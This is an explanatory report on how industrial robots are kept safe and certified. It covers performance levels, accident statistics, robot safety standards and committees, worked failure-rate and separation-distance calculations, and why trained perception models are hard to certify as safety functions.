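# Safety, robustness and certification of AI in industrial robotics

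## Industrial robots, their safety functions and where AI enters

An industrial robot is a machine that moves parts or tools under a program its owner can change. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts industrial robots using the definition from the standards organisation ISO, which describes one as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers kept people safe by fencing off the robot and stopping it whenever someone opened the gate. This worked because engineers could specify in advance what the robot would do, and because stopping it depended on only a few simple devices.

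Robots now work beside people, and a growing share of their software is trained on data rather than written as rules. A part trained this way is called a *learned component*. Nobody can list in advance everything it will do, so makers, standards committees and certification bodies have to decide what evidence is enough to let a robot that contains one work near people.

### The machines and their numbers

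The typical industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor of a fenced cell, where it welds car bodies, loads presses or stacks boxes. About 5 million industrial robots worked in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea, according to the November 2026 figures in IFR's *Press Releases*.

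Collaborative arms, or cobots, are lighter arms meant to work close to people, often without a full fence. Their makers limit force and speed and add sensors that detect contact. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) attributes their spread to factories wanting to set robots up quickly and move them to other jobs when the process changes. The name "cobot" describes only the arm, and the job can still be dangerous, for example if the arm holds a knife. IFR's headline figures do not separate cobots from other industrial robots. The consultancy Interact Analysis expects cobot revenue to grow by 17.8% a year in China and 11% a year elsewhere up to 2030, according to Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30*.

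Mobile robots carry goods between stations and navigate with maps they build from their own sensor data. The IFR classifies them as service robots, so the 5 million figure excludes them. A sample of 238 service robot suppliers sold 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, according to the IFR release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). This is not a world total, and it counts sales rather than robots in use.

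The same sample contains about 7,000 full-size humanoids (human-shaped robots taller than 140 cm). Most of their current applications are narrow, and many still need a person to steer the robot remotely. So for now, certifying AI in industrial robots mostly concerns arms and vehicles.

### One cell through a working cycle

In an example cell, an arm picks metal castings from a heap in a bin and sets them in a tray. Every few minutes a worker walks in to swap the full tray for an empty one. A fence closes three sides of the cell. A laser scanner monitors the floor on the open side, and the arm stops when someone steps into the scanner's field.

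In older cells, castings had to arrive in fixed positions, and the arm replayed a stored path. Kube and colleagues divide robot control into five levels, starting with fixed programs of this kind. At the second level, sensors adjust a few parameters of a fixed program. The third level uses models trained for a single problem on a single set of hardware, and the fourth uses broadly trained models that engineers adapt to a new task with little effort. At the fifth level, robots take on a new task from an instruction alone.

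The cycle begins with a camera image. A trained model marks the outline of each casting and estimates how it lies. *AI robots in industrial automation* (Naden, 2026) describes similar components at BMW, which sells about 2.5 million vehicles a year in 40 models with around 100 options per car. These components are trained on real and synthetic data and help robots find parts and bring them to the right place. If the model in the casting cell gets a part's position wrong, the gripper closes on air or hits the bin. This can damage the casting or the gripper, but it hurts someone only if the arm goes where a person is standing and nothing else stops it.

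Next, a trained grasp planner uses the image to propose contact points for the gripper. If these are poorly chosen, a casting weighing several kilograms can slip out while the arm swings at full speed and injure a person outside the arm's reach. Engineers know this hazard from ordinary grippers and deal with it by using a higher fence or a lower speed.

To move the arm, a conventional planner computes a path from the known geometry of the cell. A learned controller may instead output joint velocities or forces directly, many times a second. The most ambitious version is the *vision-language-action model*, a large trained model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the castings in the tray") into robot movements. An error at this stage can send the arm anywhere its motors can take it, so it can strike anyone within reach. Such errors are also hard to foresee. Heer warns in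 *Safety and security demand robust governance* that robots with machine learning do not always behave the same way twice, so workers may count on a regularity that is no longer there.

AI models that control robots are not yet mature by industrial standards. Kube and colleagues used a language model to rate 324 broadly trained models capable of handling objects against 149 criteria for factory use, and compared its ratings with expert judgements. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. The ratings are based on published work rather than tests of robots in factories, but the shortfall is large enough that the conclusion would hold even with considerable error in the ratings.

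When the worker enters to change the tray, the laser scanner measures distances and a fixed rule stops the arm if a distance is too short. This needs no training. A camera with a trained model could also, for example, tell a person from a pallet truck and avoid a needless stop. But if it misses the worker, the arm keeps moving with a person beside it, and this cell has no backup device. An error by a learned component leads more directly to injury here than anywhere else one may be used.

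The last place AI enters is outside the robot's cycle, when an engineer uses an optimisation program to tune the arm's speeds or a language model to write the robot's program. A mistake then repeats in every cycle, but the engineer can read and test the program before anyone goes near the arm, which isn't possible when a model generates movements during operation. However, protection depends on some settings, such as the size of the scanner's field. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the protective parts of machine controls, has rules for changing such settings by software. According to a guide from the German accident insurers, DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), these rules cover only manual changes by authorised people, not automatic ones.

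A model's sophistication therefore matters less for safety than whether something else protects people from its errors. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model can repeatedly ruin castings without hurting anyone, provided a working scanner stops the robot when someone comes near. If a small model that detects people replaces the scanner, a single missed detection can let the robot injure someone.

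### Hazards, safety functions and performance levels

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm that can crush someone, a casting that can fall, or the sharp edge of a gripper. *Risk* combines how severe the harm could be with how likely it is. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), following the risk assessment standard ISO 12100, breaks likelihood down into how often people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether they could get out of the way. Designers must reduce the risk in a fixed order. They first try to design the hazard out, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings, training and protective clothing only for the risk that remains.

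A *safety function* is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Stopping the arm when someone enters the casting cell is a safety function, but finding castings isn't. The function includes the sensor, the logic that evaluates its signal and the devices that take power from the motors. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires the designer to specify, among other things, which event triggers the function, how the machine reacts, how long the reaction may take and under what conditions the machine may restart. For the casting cell, the designer might specify that the arm must brake to a standstill within half a second when a person enters the sensor's field, and may restart only after the worker has left and pressed a reset button.

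The *safe state* is the condition that the machine must reach. It is usually standstill, but cutting the power does not always produce a safe state. A raised axis can sink under its load unless a mechanical brake holds it, and a two-legged humanoid falls over.

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control systems performing their protective functions correctly. It includes the switch that stops the arm when someone opens a gate in the fence, but not the fence itself, which protects people without any control system.

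ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions in five *performance levels* (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. The standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) use *safety integrity levels* (SIL) for the same purpose, with levels 1 to 3 for machinery. Both scales refer to the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD), which the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 shortens to PFH and describes as a frequency, with no technical change. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed, whereas a scanner that stops the arm for no reason has failed safely.

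The ranges below are those that Lundteigen gives. The third column converts them into years of continuous operation.

| PL (ISO 13849-1) | Dangerous failures per hour (PFHD) | Average time to one dangerous failure | SIL (IEC 62061) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
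| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The risk assessment determines which level a function needs. Lundteigen works through the example of a switch that stops a circular saw when the operator opens its door, and arrives at PL d by the ISO method and SIL 2 by the IEC method, which cover the same range of dangerous failure rates. Dangerous failures at this level are rare on a single machine but add up across a fleet. In a thousand identical cells that run round the clock, a function at the weak end of PL d would fail dangerously about nine times a year in total. Such a failure can injure someone only if a person enters the cell before anyone notices the fault.

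Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the text of ISO 13849-1, a performance level depends on the design process, the software and the operating environment as well as on how rarely the components fail. Engineers designed the scheme for parts that break and programs that contain mistakes, but a trained detector may overlook a crouching worker in dim light without having a broken part or a faulty line of code. DGUV notes that the standard's section on software contains no specific requirements for AI.

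*Robustness* is the degree to which a stated aspect of performance holds up under stated disturbances and changes of conditions. The claim that a vision system "is robust" can't be tested unless it specifies both the performance and the conditions, for example that the system still finds 98 of 100 castings when the light falls by half. Robustness is also different from safety. A scanner that stops the arm whenever it detects dust protects people but makes the robot cell unusable, while a vision system that finds castings reliably does nothing to protect people near the robot.

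Any claim of either kind holds within *conditions of use*, the declared range of tasks, people, objects, lighting and layout. These are similar to what ISO 12100 calls the limits of the machine. Lundteigen's account of those limits includes user training, the space the machine moves in, its service life, the materials it handles, and surroundings such as temperature and dust. A learned component makes the list longer, because its behaviour can depend on things that do not affect a light-beam sensor, such as the colour of a worker's overalls.

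### Who checks, and on what evidence

*Verifying* a safety function means checking it against its specification, for example by comparing the performance level a design achieves with the level it needs. *Validating* it means checking that the finished function protects people in the machine it is meant for. *Testing* means running the function and observing what happens, and it can serve either purpose. The company that designs the function normally does all of this itself. DGUV stresses that, for validation, every design needs at least a functional test as well as analysis on paper. In the casting cell, someone has to trigger the scanner and measure how long the arm takes to stop.

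*Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements of laws or standards. In the European Union, the maker of a machine can usually carry it out alone, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. The maker may also bring in an outside assessor, and for some products the law requires a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised for the task. *Certification* is a narrower term, used when an independent body examines a product and confirms in writing that it conforms.

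A laser scanner typically comes with such a certificate, and often the arm does too, but certifying these parts does not certify the cell. Lundteigen explains that under the European rules, a company that assembles machines from several makers counts as a machine builder and has to assess the whole assembly. A factory that later changes what its machine does may also become a machine builder.

The evidence behind all these checks comes in two forms. *Model-based evidence* is a safety conclusion derived by proof or computation from a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the scanner and arm together need half a second to stop the arm. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the scanner's field must extend at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus a margin for measurement error. This conclusion holds for every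 worker who walks no faster, and it doesn't require testing on any of them. It fails if someone runs, or if a worn brake takes longer to stop the arm than the model assumes.

Engineers have no comparable equation for predicting when a trained camera system will recognise a person. They rely instead on *data-driven evidence*, a conclusion drawn statistically from tests or operating records. Suppose that engineers stage 3,000 approaches to the cell and the camera detects every one. A system that missed one approach in 1,000 would detect all 3,000 only about 5% of the time, so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below one in 1,000. This result applies to approaches like the ones they staged, so tests done only in daylight would provide little evidence about detection during the night shift.

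## Why safety and robustness come first in the standards

The plainest reason to put safety ahead of a robot's other qualities is that a robot arm turns a wrong output into movement within a fraction of a second, so a person standing in its path has no chance to check it first. When a wrong answer appears on a screen, someone usually reads it before it does any harm. The law, the cost of stopping a plant and the way trained models fail in unfamiliar conditions are further reasons, though some are stronger than others.

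### The accident record

In 1979 a robot arm in a US car plant struck and killed a worker, the first robot-related death in the country, and kept running for about half an hour before anyone found the body. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes this case and counts 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots, and in 32 the robot struck the person while moving under its own power.

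That is a small number for factory machinery. Forklifts were the source of 84 US work deaths in 2024 alone, according to the National Safety Council's *Detailed nonfatal data starting in 2021-2022*. Neither figure is adjusted for the number of machines in use or people working near them, so the comparison shows only that robots are not a leading cause of death at work.

Injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in US employers' reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. Compensation claims also include minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, and in 85% of them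 the worker missed no more than a week. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019.

Many of these accidents happened after production had gone wrong. In Germany, more than three quarters of accidents at robot installations from 2010 to 2018 occurred while someone was clearing a fault, according to insurers' figures in Umbreit's *Industrierobotik* (2021). Lee and colleagues report that 43% of the Korean accidents happened during maintenance and 46% during operation, but the typical accident during operation also involved an irregular job, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. In 24 of the 41 deaths Layne examined, someone was doing maintenance.

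A death in South Korea in September 2026 followed the same pattern. A crew at a food plant stopped a palletising robot to fix a problem, told everyone to leave, and restarted it without noticing a man still tidying products on a pallet. He died four days later. Seol (2026) reported the death in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* ("Robot restarted with worker still inside") and did not mention AI.

The number of accidents involving AI is unknown. US injury statistics have no separate code even for robots, so Layne had to search written accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Most of the machines involved appeared to be traditional industrial robots. Suresh and colleagues classed 34 claims (3.2%) as involving autonomous or automatic robots, but one of these claims involved a guided vehicle that rolled over a worker's hand, and guided vehicles can operate without AI.

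Public lists of AI incidents use even looser criteria. The OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) classes a 2021 injury in Texas as an AI incident because the robot was "likely AI-enabled or automated". The AI Incident Database's *A Robot at a Tesla Factory in Texas Allegedly Injured an Engineer* covers the same injury and describes only a malfunctioning machine for handling car parts. In the OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025), the main sign of AI is that a humanoid robot hanging from a crane moved violently and unexpectedly.

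The accident record therefore can't show whether AI has made robots more dangerous. The case for putting safety first in AI standards is that a robot's wrong movement can harm a person, as the record does show, and that learned components are expected to control more of robots' movements.

### Law and money

A buyer can judge whether a robot is fast and accurate enough, and can refuse to pay if it isn't. The worker who later stands beside it has no say in the purchase. This is a good reason for the law to treat safety differently from performance, as it does in the European Union, where a company may sell a slow robot but not one that fails the essential safety requirements.

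Standards matter commercially because of the *presumption of conformity*. If a maker follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially listed for this purpose), authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Umbreit shows a specimen declaration of conformity in which the maker of a robot cell lists the standards it has applied. Without such a standard, the maker has to show in its own way that the machine meets each requirement, and bears the risk that an authority rejects its argument. Companies therefore have a direct financial interest in what a safety standard contains and how soon it appears.

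This mechanism favours safety only because the law makes safety a condition of sale. Once legislators do the same for cybersecurity or data governance, a harmonised standard on those subjects becomes just as valuable.

It is harder to establish whether robot standards have made people safer. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, even though robots became more common, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that the safety standards of those years contributed. But they did not compare robots with other machines or count the hours people worked near robots, so better equipment or a general decline in claims could explain part of the fall.

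### The cost of change, and an argument from 2022

Plants also have economic reasons to want dependable robots. Vermesan, Coppola and colleagues (2022) described these in *Current Challenges of AI Standardisation in the Digitising Industry*, based on their experience in three European research projects on AI in factories and vehicles. They argued that failures and changes at a large plant are very expensive. Testing an AI system on a real production line takes a lot of time, and a change to the process often means assessing its compliance again.

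Existing safety standards were "not compatible with AI methods, such as machine learning and computer vision". They had no criteria for judging such systems and no ways to check compliance. Vermesan and colleagues concluded that certification bodies would have to put more trust in simulation and other virtual tests, alongside field tests. They expected standards committees to extend the old standards to AI until these became too complex to use, and then to write new ones.

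The chapter gives no figures for the cost of stoppages or reassessments. Its economic argument also supports reliability more than safety. A protective stop interrupts production just as a breakdown does, so a manager who cared only about output would want fewer of both. Most partners in one of the projects, AI4DI, wanted standardisation to aim at efficient processes and good products. Vermesan and colleagues treat safety as a requirement for reaching that aim, since a product that fails safety certification has not achieved its goal, however efficient it is.

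Part of the gap has closed since then. ISO revised its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 2025, and ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440 on AI in safety-critical systems. Jelizaveta Konstantinova describes the draft in a report for the IET, a professional body for engineers, on the 2026 European Robotics Forum. The draft extends established safety engineering, as Vermesan and colleagues had expected. It would require engineers to consider faults that come from data, such as poor coverage or drift, to evaluate performance statistically with stated confidence levels, and to monitor the system in operation.

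EIC Communities' *AI in Robotics*, a policy brief from a European Innovation Council programme, reports that researchers and companies at workshops in 2025 still complained that there were no unified safety benchmarks for AI in robots and no settled way to test a system that keeps learning in use. Only 14 people took part, so their views may not represent the industry.

### Why robustness belongs with safety

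A safety claim means little if performance drops sharply outside the test conditions. Suppose a camera system misses one approaching worker in 1,000 in daylight and one in 20 in dim light, and a tenth of all approaches happen in dim light. The overall miss rate is then about six in 1,000, six times the daylight rate, and about 85% of the misses happen in dim light.

This argument applies only where a learned component has to protect people, which excludes the casting cell, where a laser scanner protects them. Vermesan and colleagues go too far when they write that robustness guarantees proper operation, since a system that withstands every listed disturbance can still fail under an unlisted one.

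The accident record suggests a second connection between robustness and safety, which holds even when the AI has no protective role. People get hurt while clearing faults, and a vision system that copes badly with change produces more faults to clear. If the arm makes 3,000 picks in a shift and one in 1,000 ends in a jam, someone enters the cell three times. If a new supplier's shinier castings raise the rate to one in 100, someone enters 30 times. The worker's safety on each entry depends on stopping the robot properly and on nobody restarting it too soon. Poor robustness can therefore raise the risk of injury even if no safety function fails.

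### The committees and their work

ISO's robotics committee, ISO/TC 299, is responsible for ISO 10218 and most other international robot standards. The Swedish standards institute runs its secretariat, and 33 national bodies are full members. ISO lists 16 working groups, five of which have "safety" in their names. These five cover industrial robots (WG 3), service robots (WG 2), legged and other balancing robots (WG 12), industrial mobile robots (WG 14), and industrial and service robots together (WG 13). Another group, WG 8, works on biomechanical data for physical contact between people and robots.

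In mid-2026 the committee had 23 projects under development. Sorted by their titles in ISO's work programme, they look like this:

| Subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | Service robots, legged industrial robots, physical contact; two concern medical robots |
| Performance tests | 4 | Legged locomotion, travelling around people |
| Interfaces, communication and infrastructure | 4 | Communication between mobile robots, use of lifts and doors |
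| Modularity | 3 | Perception modules |
| Other | 4 | Vocabulary, energy use, datasets for humanoids, autonomy in medical equipment |

Safety is the largest subject but makes up only about a third of the list. Two of the performance projects, on travelling around people and on a soft cover that detects contact, also concern safety. Counting titles doesn't measure effort or legal weight, and a standard that supports a declaration of conformity matters more to a maker than one on energy measurement. None of the 23 titles mentions AI or machine learning.

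ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, handles that subject and exchanges documents with TC 299. Safety was a small part of SC 42's work in 2022. Of the 29 SC 42 standards and projects that Vermesan and colleagues listed, one concerned functional safety, two concerned the robustness of neural networks, and ten concerned data. The committee has since published the second of the two robustness standards, ISO/IEC 24029-2, and is now working on TS 22440, among other projects.

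The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have run a joint AI committee, JTC 21, since 2021. More than 300 experts from over 20 countries work there, partly on harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. The telecommunications standards body ETSI has one committee on securing AI against attack and another on test methods. Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026), in *Review of EU and international standards*, collected 886 published and draft standards from these three committees, from SC 42 and from the international committee for information security. They picked the two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 for close study. They had searched for robustness and cybersecurity from the start, so their choice shows how useful these standards are to one project, not how the committees rank their work.

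The German standards institute DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE produced a national plan, the *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence (2nd Edition)*. More than 570 experts identified 116 needs for standards under nine topics. Safety and security together form one topic. Industrial automation is another, and there the roadmap's summary focuses on data models, the integration of AI systems and the interaction of people and machines. The first of the roadmap's six main recommendations is a certification programme for trustworthy AI, and two of the others concern data.

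Safety comes first in these programmes in the sense that a robot can't lawfully reach the market without it, although the committees spend most of their time on other work.

### The case for other priorities

The safety requirement has to come before data quality, even if work on the data begins sooner. Until someone has specified how reliably a detector must find crouching workers, for example, nobody can say how many of them the dataset needs. There is still a strong case for putting data quality first, because a detector trained on a dataset with no crouching workers can overlook them, and later testing won't fix that.

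The case for interoperability is mainly commercial. Factories want to combine arms, grippers and vehicles from different makers, and DIN emphasises exchange between companies. Participants in the EIC workshops also raised a safety concern, that two systems might interpret the same command differently. This problem hardly arises with a single fenced arm, but it grows with the number of vehicles sharing an aisle.

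Cybersecurity is harder to rank below safety, because safety depends on it. Performance levels are based on failure rates for faults that occur in different machines at different times. No failure rate covers an intruder, who can shrink the scanner's field in a thousand cells on the same night. Vermesan and colleagues make the related point that the outputs of learned components can go badly wrong if someone tampers with the data.

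Workers' interests are the least represented. Trade unions and cooperatives made up 2% of the contributors to the German roadmap, while companies made up 49%. This can affect how people explain accidents. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of their 369 cases directly to unsafe behaviour, but a worker who clears a jam without stopping the robot may have a production target that leaves no time for a restart. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers face particular risks. Staff from temporary employment agencies made 114 of the Ohio claims, 98 of them in manufacturing.

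A protective stop also does little to prevent some of the injuries workers suffer around robots. Overexertion (for instance, from lifting robot parts or loading a machine) and falls, slips and trips together made up 31% of the Ohio claims and 57% of their cost, though a handful of very expensive cases inflate the cost share. Preventing these injuries calls for better lifting equipment, safer access and less strenuous work.

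## How a robot safety function is certified, and what a learned component breaks

A company that builds a robot cell has to show that each safety function is reliable enough for the risk it controls. The procedure in ISO 13849-1 goes from a risk assessment to a figure for dangerous failures per hour (PFHD), and then to tests on the finished machine. Engineers developed it for switches, relays and programmed controllers, and several of its steps don't work for a trained model.

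### From the hazard to the architecture

The designer begins with the risk assessment. For each hazard that a control system must address, the designer uses a decision tree to convert severity, exposure and the chance of escape into a required performance level (PL). In the casting cell, a blow from the arm could kill, and a worker walks in every few minutes. If the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to step aside, the required level is PL d. Otherwise it is PL e. The IEC standards follow the same pattern, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). One table converts risk parameters into a safety integrity level, and another gives the protective measures for that level. Engineers have some freedom to combine measures.

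ISO 13849-1 then sorts the architecture into category B, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds regular automatic tests. Categories 3 and 4 normally use two channels, for example two contactors (heavy-duty relays) that can each cut the power to the motors. If the contacts of one weld together, the other still opens. Category 4 must also tolerate an accumulation of undetected faults.

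### The quantities in the calculation

The designer now needs the *mean time to dangerous failure* of each channel. For parts that wear out, this depends on how often they switch. Suppose a tenth of a batch of contactors fail within 1 million cycles, and half of these failures are dangerous. A tenth would then have failed dangerously after about 2 million cycles. If the cell switches the contactor every ten minutes round the clock, or 52,560 times a year, the standard's formula gives 2,000,000 / (0.1 × 52,560), or about 380 years. This is an average for a large population of parts within their useful life, and no single contactor lasts that long.

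*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. A contactor can have an auxiliary contact linked mechanically to the main ones, so the controller can check after each stop whether the main contacts opened. If this check catches 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, the coverage is 99%.

Two channels help only if they don't fail together, but heat in a shared cabinet can destroy both. ISO 13849-1 therefore includes a checklist for *common-cause failures*, with points for measures such as separating the cables or using different technologies. A design with two channels needs at least 65 points.

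### A worked sum

These quantities together determine the PFHD of each part of the chain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the values from a Siemens example of an emergency stop. Someone presses a button (detection), a safety controller processes the signal (evaluation), and two contactors cut the power (reaction). The table gives dangerous failures per billion hours.

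| Part of the chain | Components | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Evaluation | Controller (2.00), input module (1.00), output module (2.00) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | | 7.36 | 12.42 |

The published ISO total is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which differs from 7.36 only by rounding. At 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, one chain would fail dangerously about once in 15,500 years of continuous operation. A thousand such cells would have one dangerous failure every 15 or 16 years, compared with about nine a year at the highest failure rate PL d allows. The chain reaches PL e because its total failure rate and each of its parts meet that level.

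The two standards give the pair of contactors the same level but different figures. The failure rate from the IEC method is five times that from the ISO method, partly because the IEC method assumes that 10% of failures affect both contactors at once. A PFHD is therefore best read as an order of magnitude. The contactors' figure also applies only if removing power is safe, which it isn't for a walking humanoid.

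An emergency stop only supplements the main protection, which in the casting cell comes from the laser scanner. The same calculation works for the scanner if the designer replaces the button's value with the scanner's and recalculates the chain's total.

This sum covers only random hardware faults. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that standards set a maximum failure probability for random faults, but prescribe methods for avoiding systematic errors, which are mistakes in design and software. A programmer doesn't assign a failure rate to bugs, but writes down what the software must do, traces each requirement to the code and tests it.

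The last step is validation. Engineers trigger the function and measure how long the arm takes to stop. They can also introduce faults, for example by disconnecting one of the two channels and checking that the other still stops the arm and that the controller then prevents a restart.

### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

ISO 13849-1 covers machines in general, while ISO 10218 sets requirements for robots. Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build robots into cells. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 chapter by chapter. It notes that ISO 10218 takes precedence where it conflicts with a general machinery standard.

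The 2011 edition had one general requirement, PL d, for robot safety functions. The new edition lists the functions separately, with the event that triggers each one and the intended result. New entries include limits on stopping time and distance, and *monitored standstill*, which checks that a stopped arm stays still. The robot maker must also give the integrator the performance level, failure rate, diagnostic coverage and response time of each function, which the integrator needs for the sum above.

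The required level now depends on the robot's class. Class I covers arms that weigh no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm per second. Their safety functions need only PL b. Every other robot is in Class II and needs PL d. The maximum rate of dangerous failures allowed under PL b is ten times that under PL d, so Class I robots can use cheaper safety parts.

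The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. It includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for people and robots sharing a workspace. If a design allows contact and relies on limited force, the integrator must measure forces and pressures, with guideline limits for 29 body regions. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise engineering costs even for simple applications.

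Makers and integrators must now also assess cybersecurity threats and protect the controls against unauthorised access. The PFHD sum still does not account for tampering, but checksums on safety settings help reveal it.

Hartmann and colleagues describe no requirement on AI or machine learning in either part. Their article covers only a selection of the changes, so either part could still mention the topic briefly, but they would probably have included a new set of requirements for learned components. A trained detector that takes over a safety function in a Class II robot would therefore have to reach PL d through the same process as a relay.

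### How much distance a slow detector costs

Learned components look especially attractive for *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before they can touch, because they could spare it needless stops. The method depends on a minimum distance between person and robot. The formulas for it come from ISO/TS 15066, and Hartmann and colleagues report that they are now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. For constant speeds, the version in ISO/TS 15066 amounts to:

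S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r the speed at which the robot approaches. T_r is the reaction time, from when the person reaches the limit to when the robot starts braking, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches ahead of the point where the sensor detects the person, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

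Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s and the robot brakes evenly to a standstill in another 0.4 s.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before braking starts.
- It covers another 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.20 m while braking.

The minimum distance is 1.10 m plus C and Z. The reaction time is realistic because the light curtain, input module, safety controller and wireless link in the test cell that Ding and colleagues built normally take a total of 60 to 100 milliseconds.

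Now suppose a camera system needs 0.1 s longer to process its images. Both the person and the robot keep moving during that time, so the required distance grows by (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.1 = 0.26 m, to 1.36 m. The designer has to use the longest possible processing time, so a model that is usually fast but sometimes slow does not reduce the required distance. Reducing the robot's speed to 0.25 m/s would cut the extra distance to about 0.19 m.

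The formula can therefore account for a learned component that is slow or that misjudges positions by a known amount, but it has no term for one that fails to detect the person at all.

### Where the procedure fails

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) sets out the difficulties and notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the same text under the same title (2024).

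The first difficulty with a learned component is specifying what it must do. A programmer can write "stop the arm if the measured distance is below 1.10 m" and check that the code does so. A developer who trains a detector instead supplies examples, which only imply the desired behaviour. The requirement "detect every person" leaves open whether a worker half hidden behind a pallet counts. TR 5469 gives the example of a person in a wheelchair. It also mentions a partial remedy: standards for protective sensors break person detection down into measurable conditions, such as how many pixels or measurement points must return a value within a given tolerance. This works for a sensor that measures distance, but it is harder to apply to a model that has to decide whether a shape is a person.

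A model's mistakes are also a different kind of failure from worn contacts. TR 5469 takes its definition of a *systematic failure* from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. Such a failure follows from a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or similar factors removes it. Failing to detect a worker normally fits this definition, because a model with fixed parameters typically gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, and replacing the camera with a new one of the same type doesn't help.

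Shared failures undermine the use of two channels. Suppose each channel misses one worker in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both channels would miss the same worker once in a million entries. If a tenth of the misses had a common cause, both would miss about one worker in 10,000. Two cameras that run copies of the same model and see nearly the same scene share almost all their misses, so the rate stays close to one in 1,000. TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. It is still an open question how different two models must be before an assessor can count them as separate channels.

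A learned detector also reduces diagnostic coverage. The controller can detect a welded contactor because its auxiliary contact is in the wrong position. But when a learned detector misses a worker, it returns the same output as for an empty floor, often with high confidence. The controller has nothing to check that output against unless another device detects the worker.

Neural networks are also hard to test. In ordinary code, testers can measure *code coverage*, the share of instructions or branches that their tests have run. This is informative because different branches usually handle different situations. But a typical neural network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image, so testing it on a single picture of an empty floor can run nearly all of its code. Full coverage therefore gives almost no information about whether the network can detect a crouching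 worker.

Engineers can't easily fix one weakness in a learned model without risking new ones. If they add pictures of crouching workers to the training data, retraining changes the parameters the model uses for every image, and it may miss people it used to detect. After a fix to conventional software, testers can often retest only the changed part and whatever depends on it, but they have to test a retrained model again in every situation.

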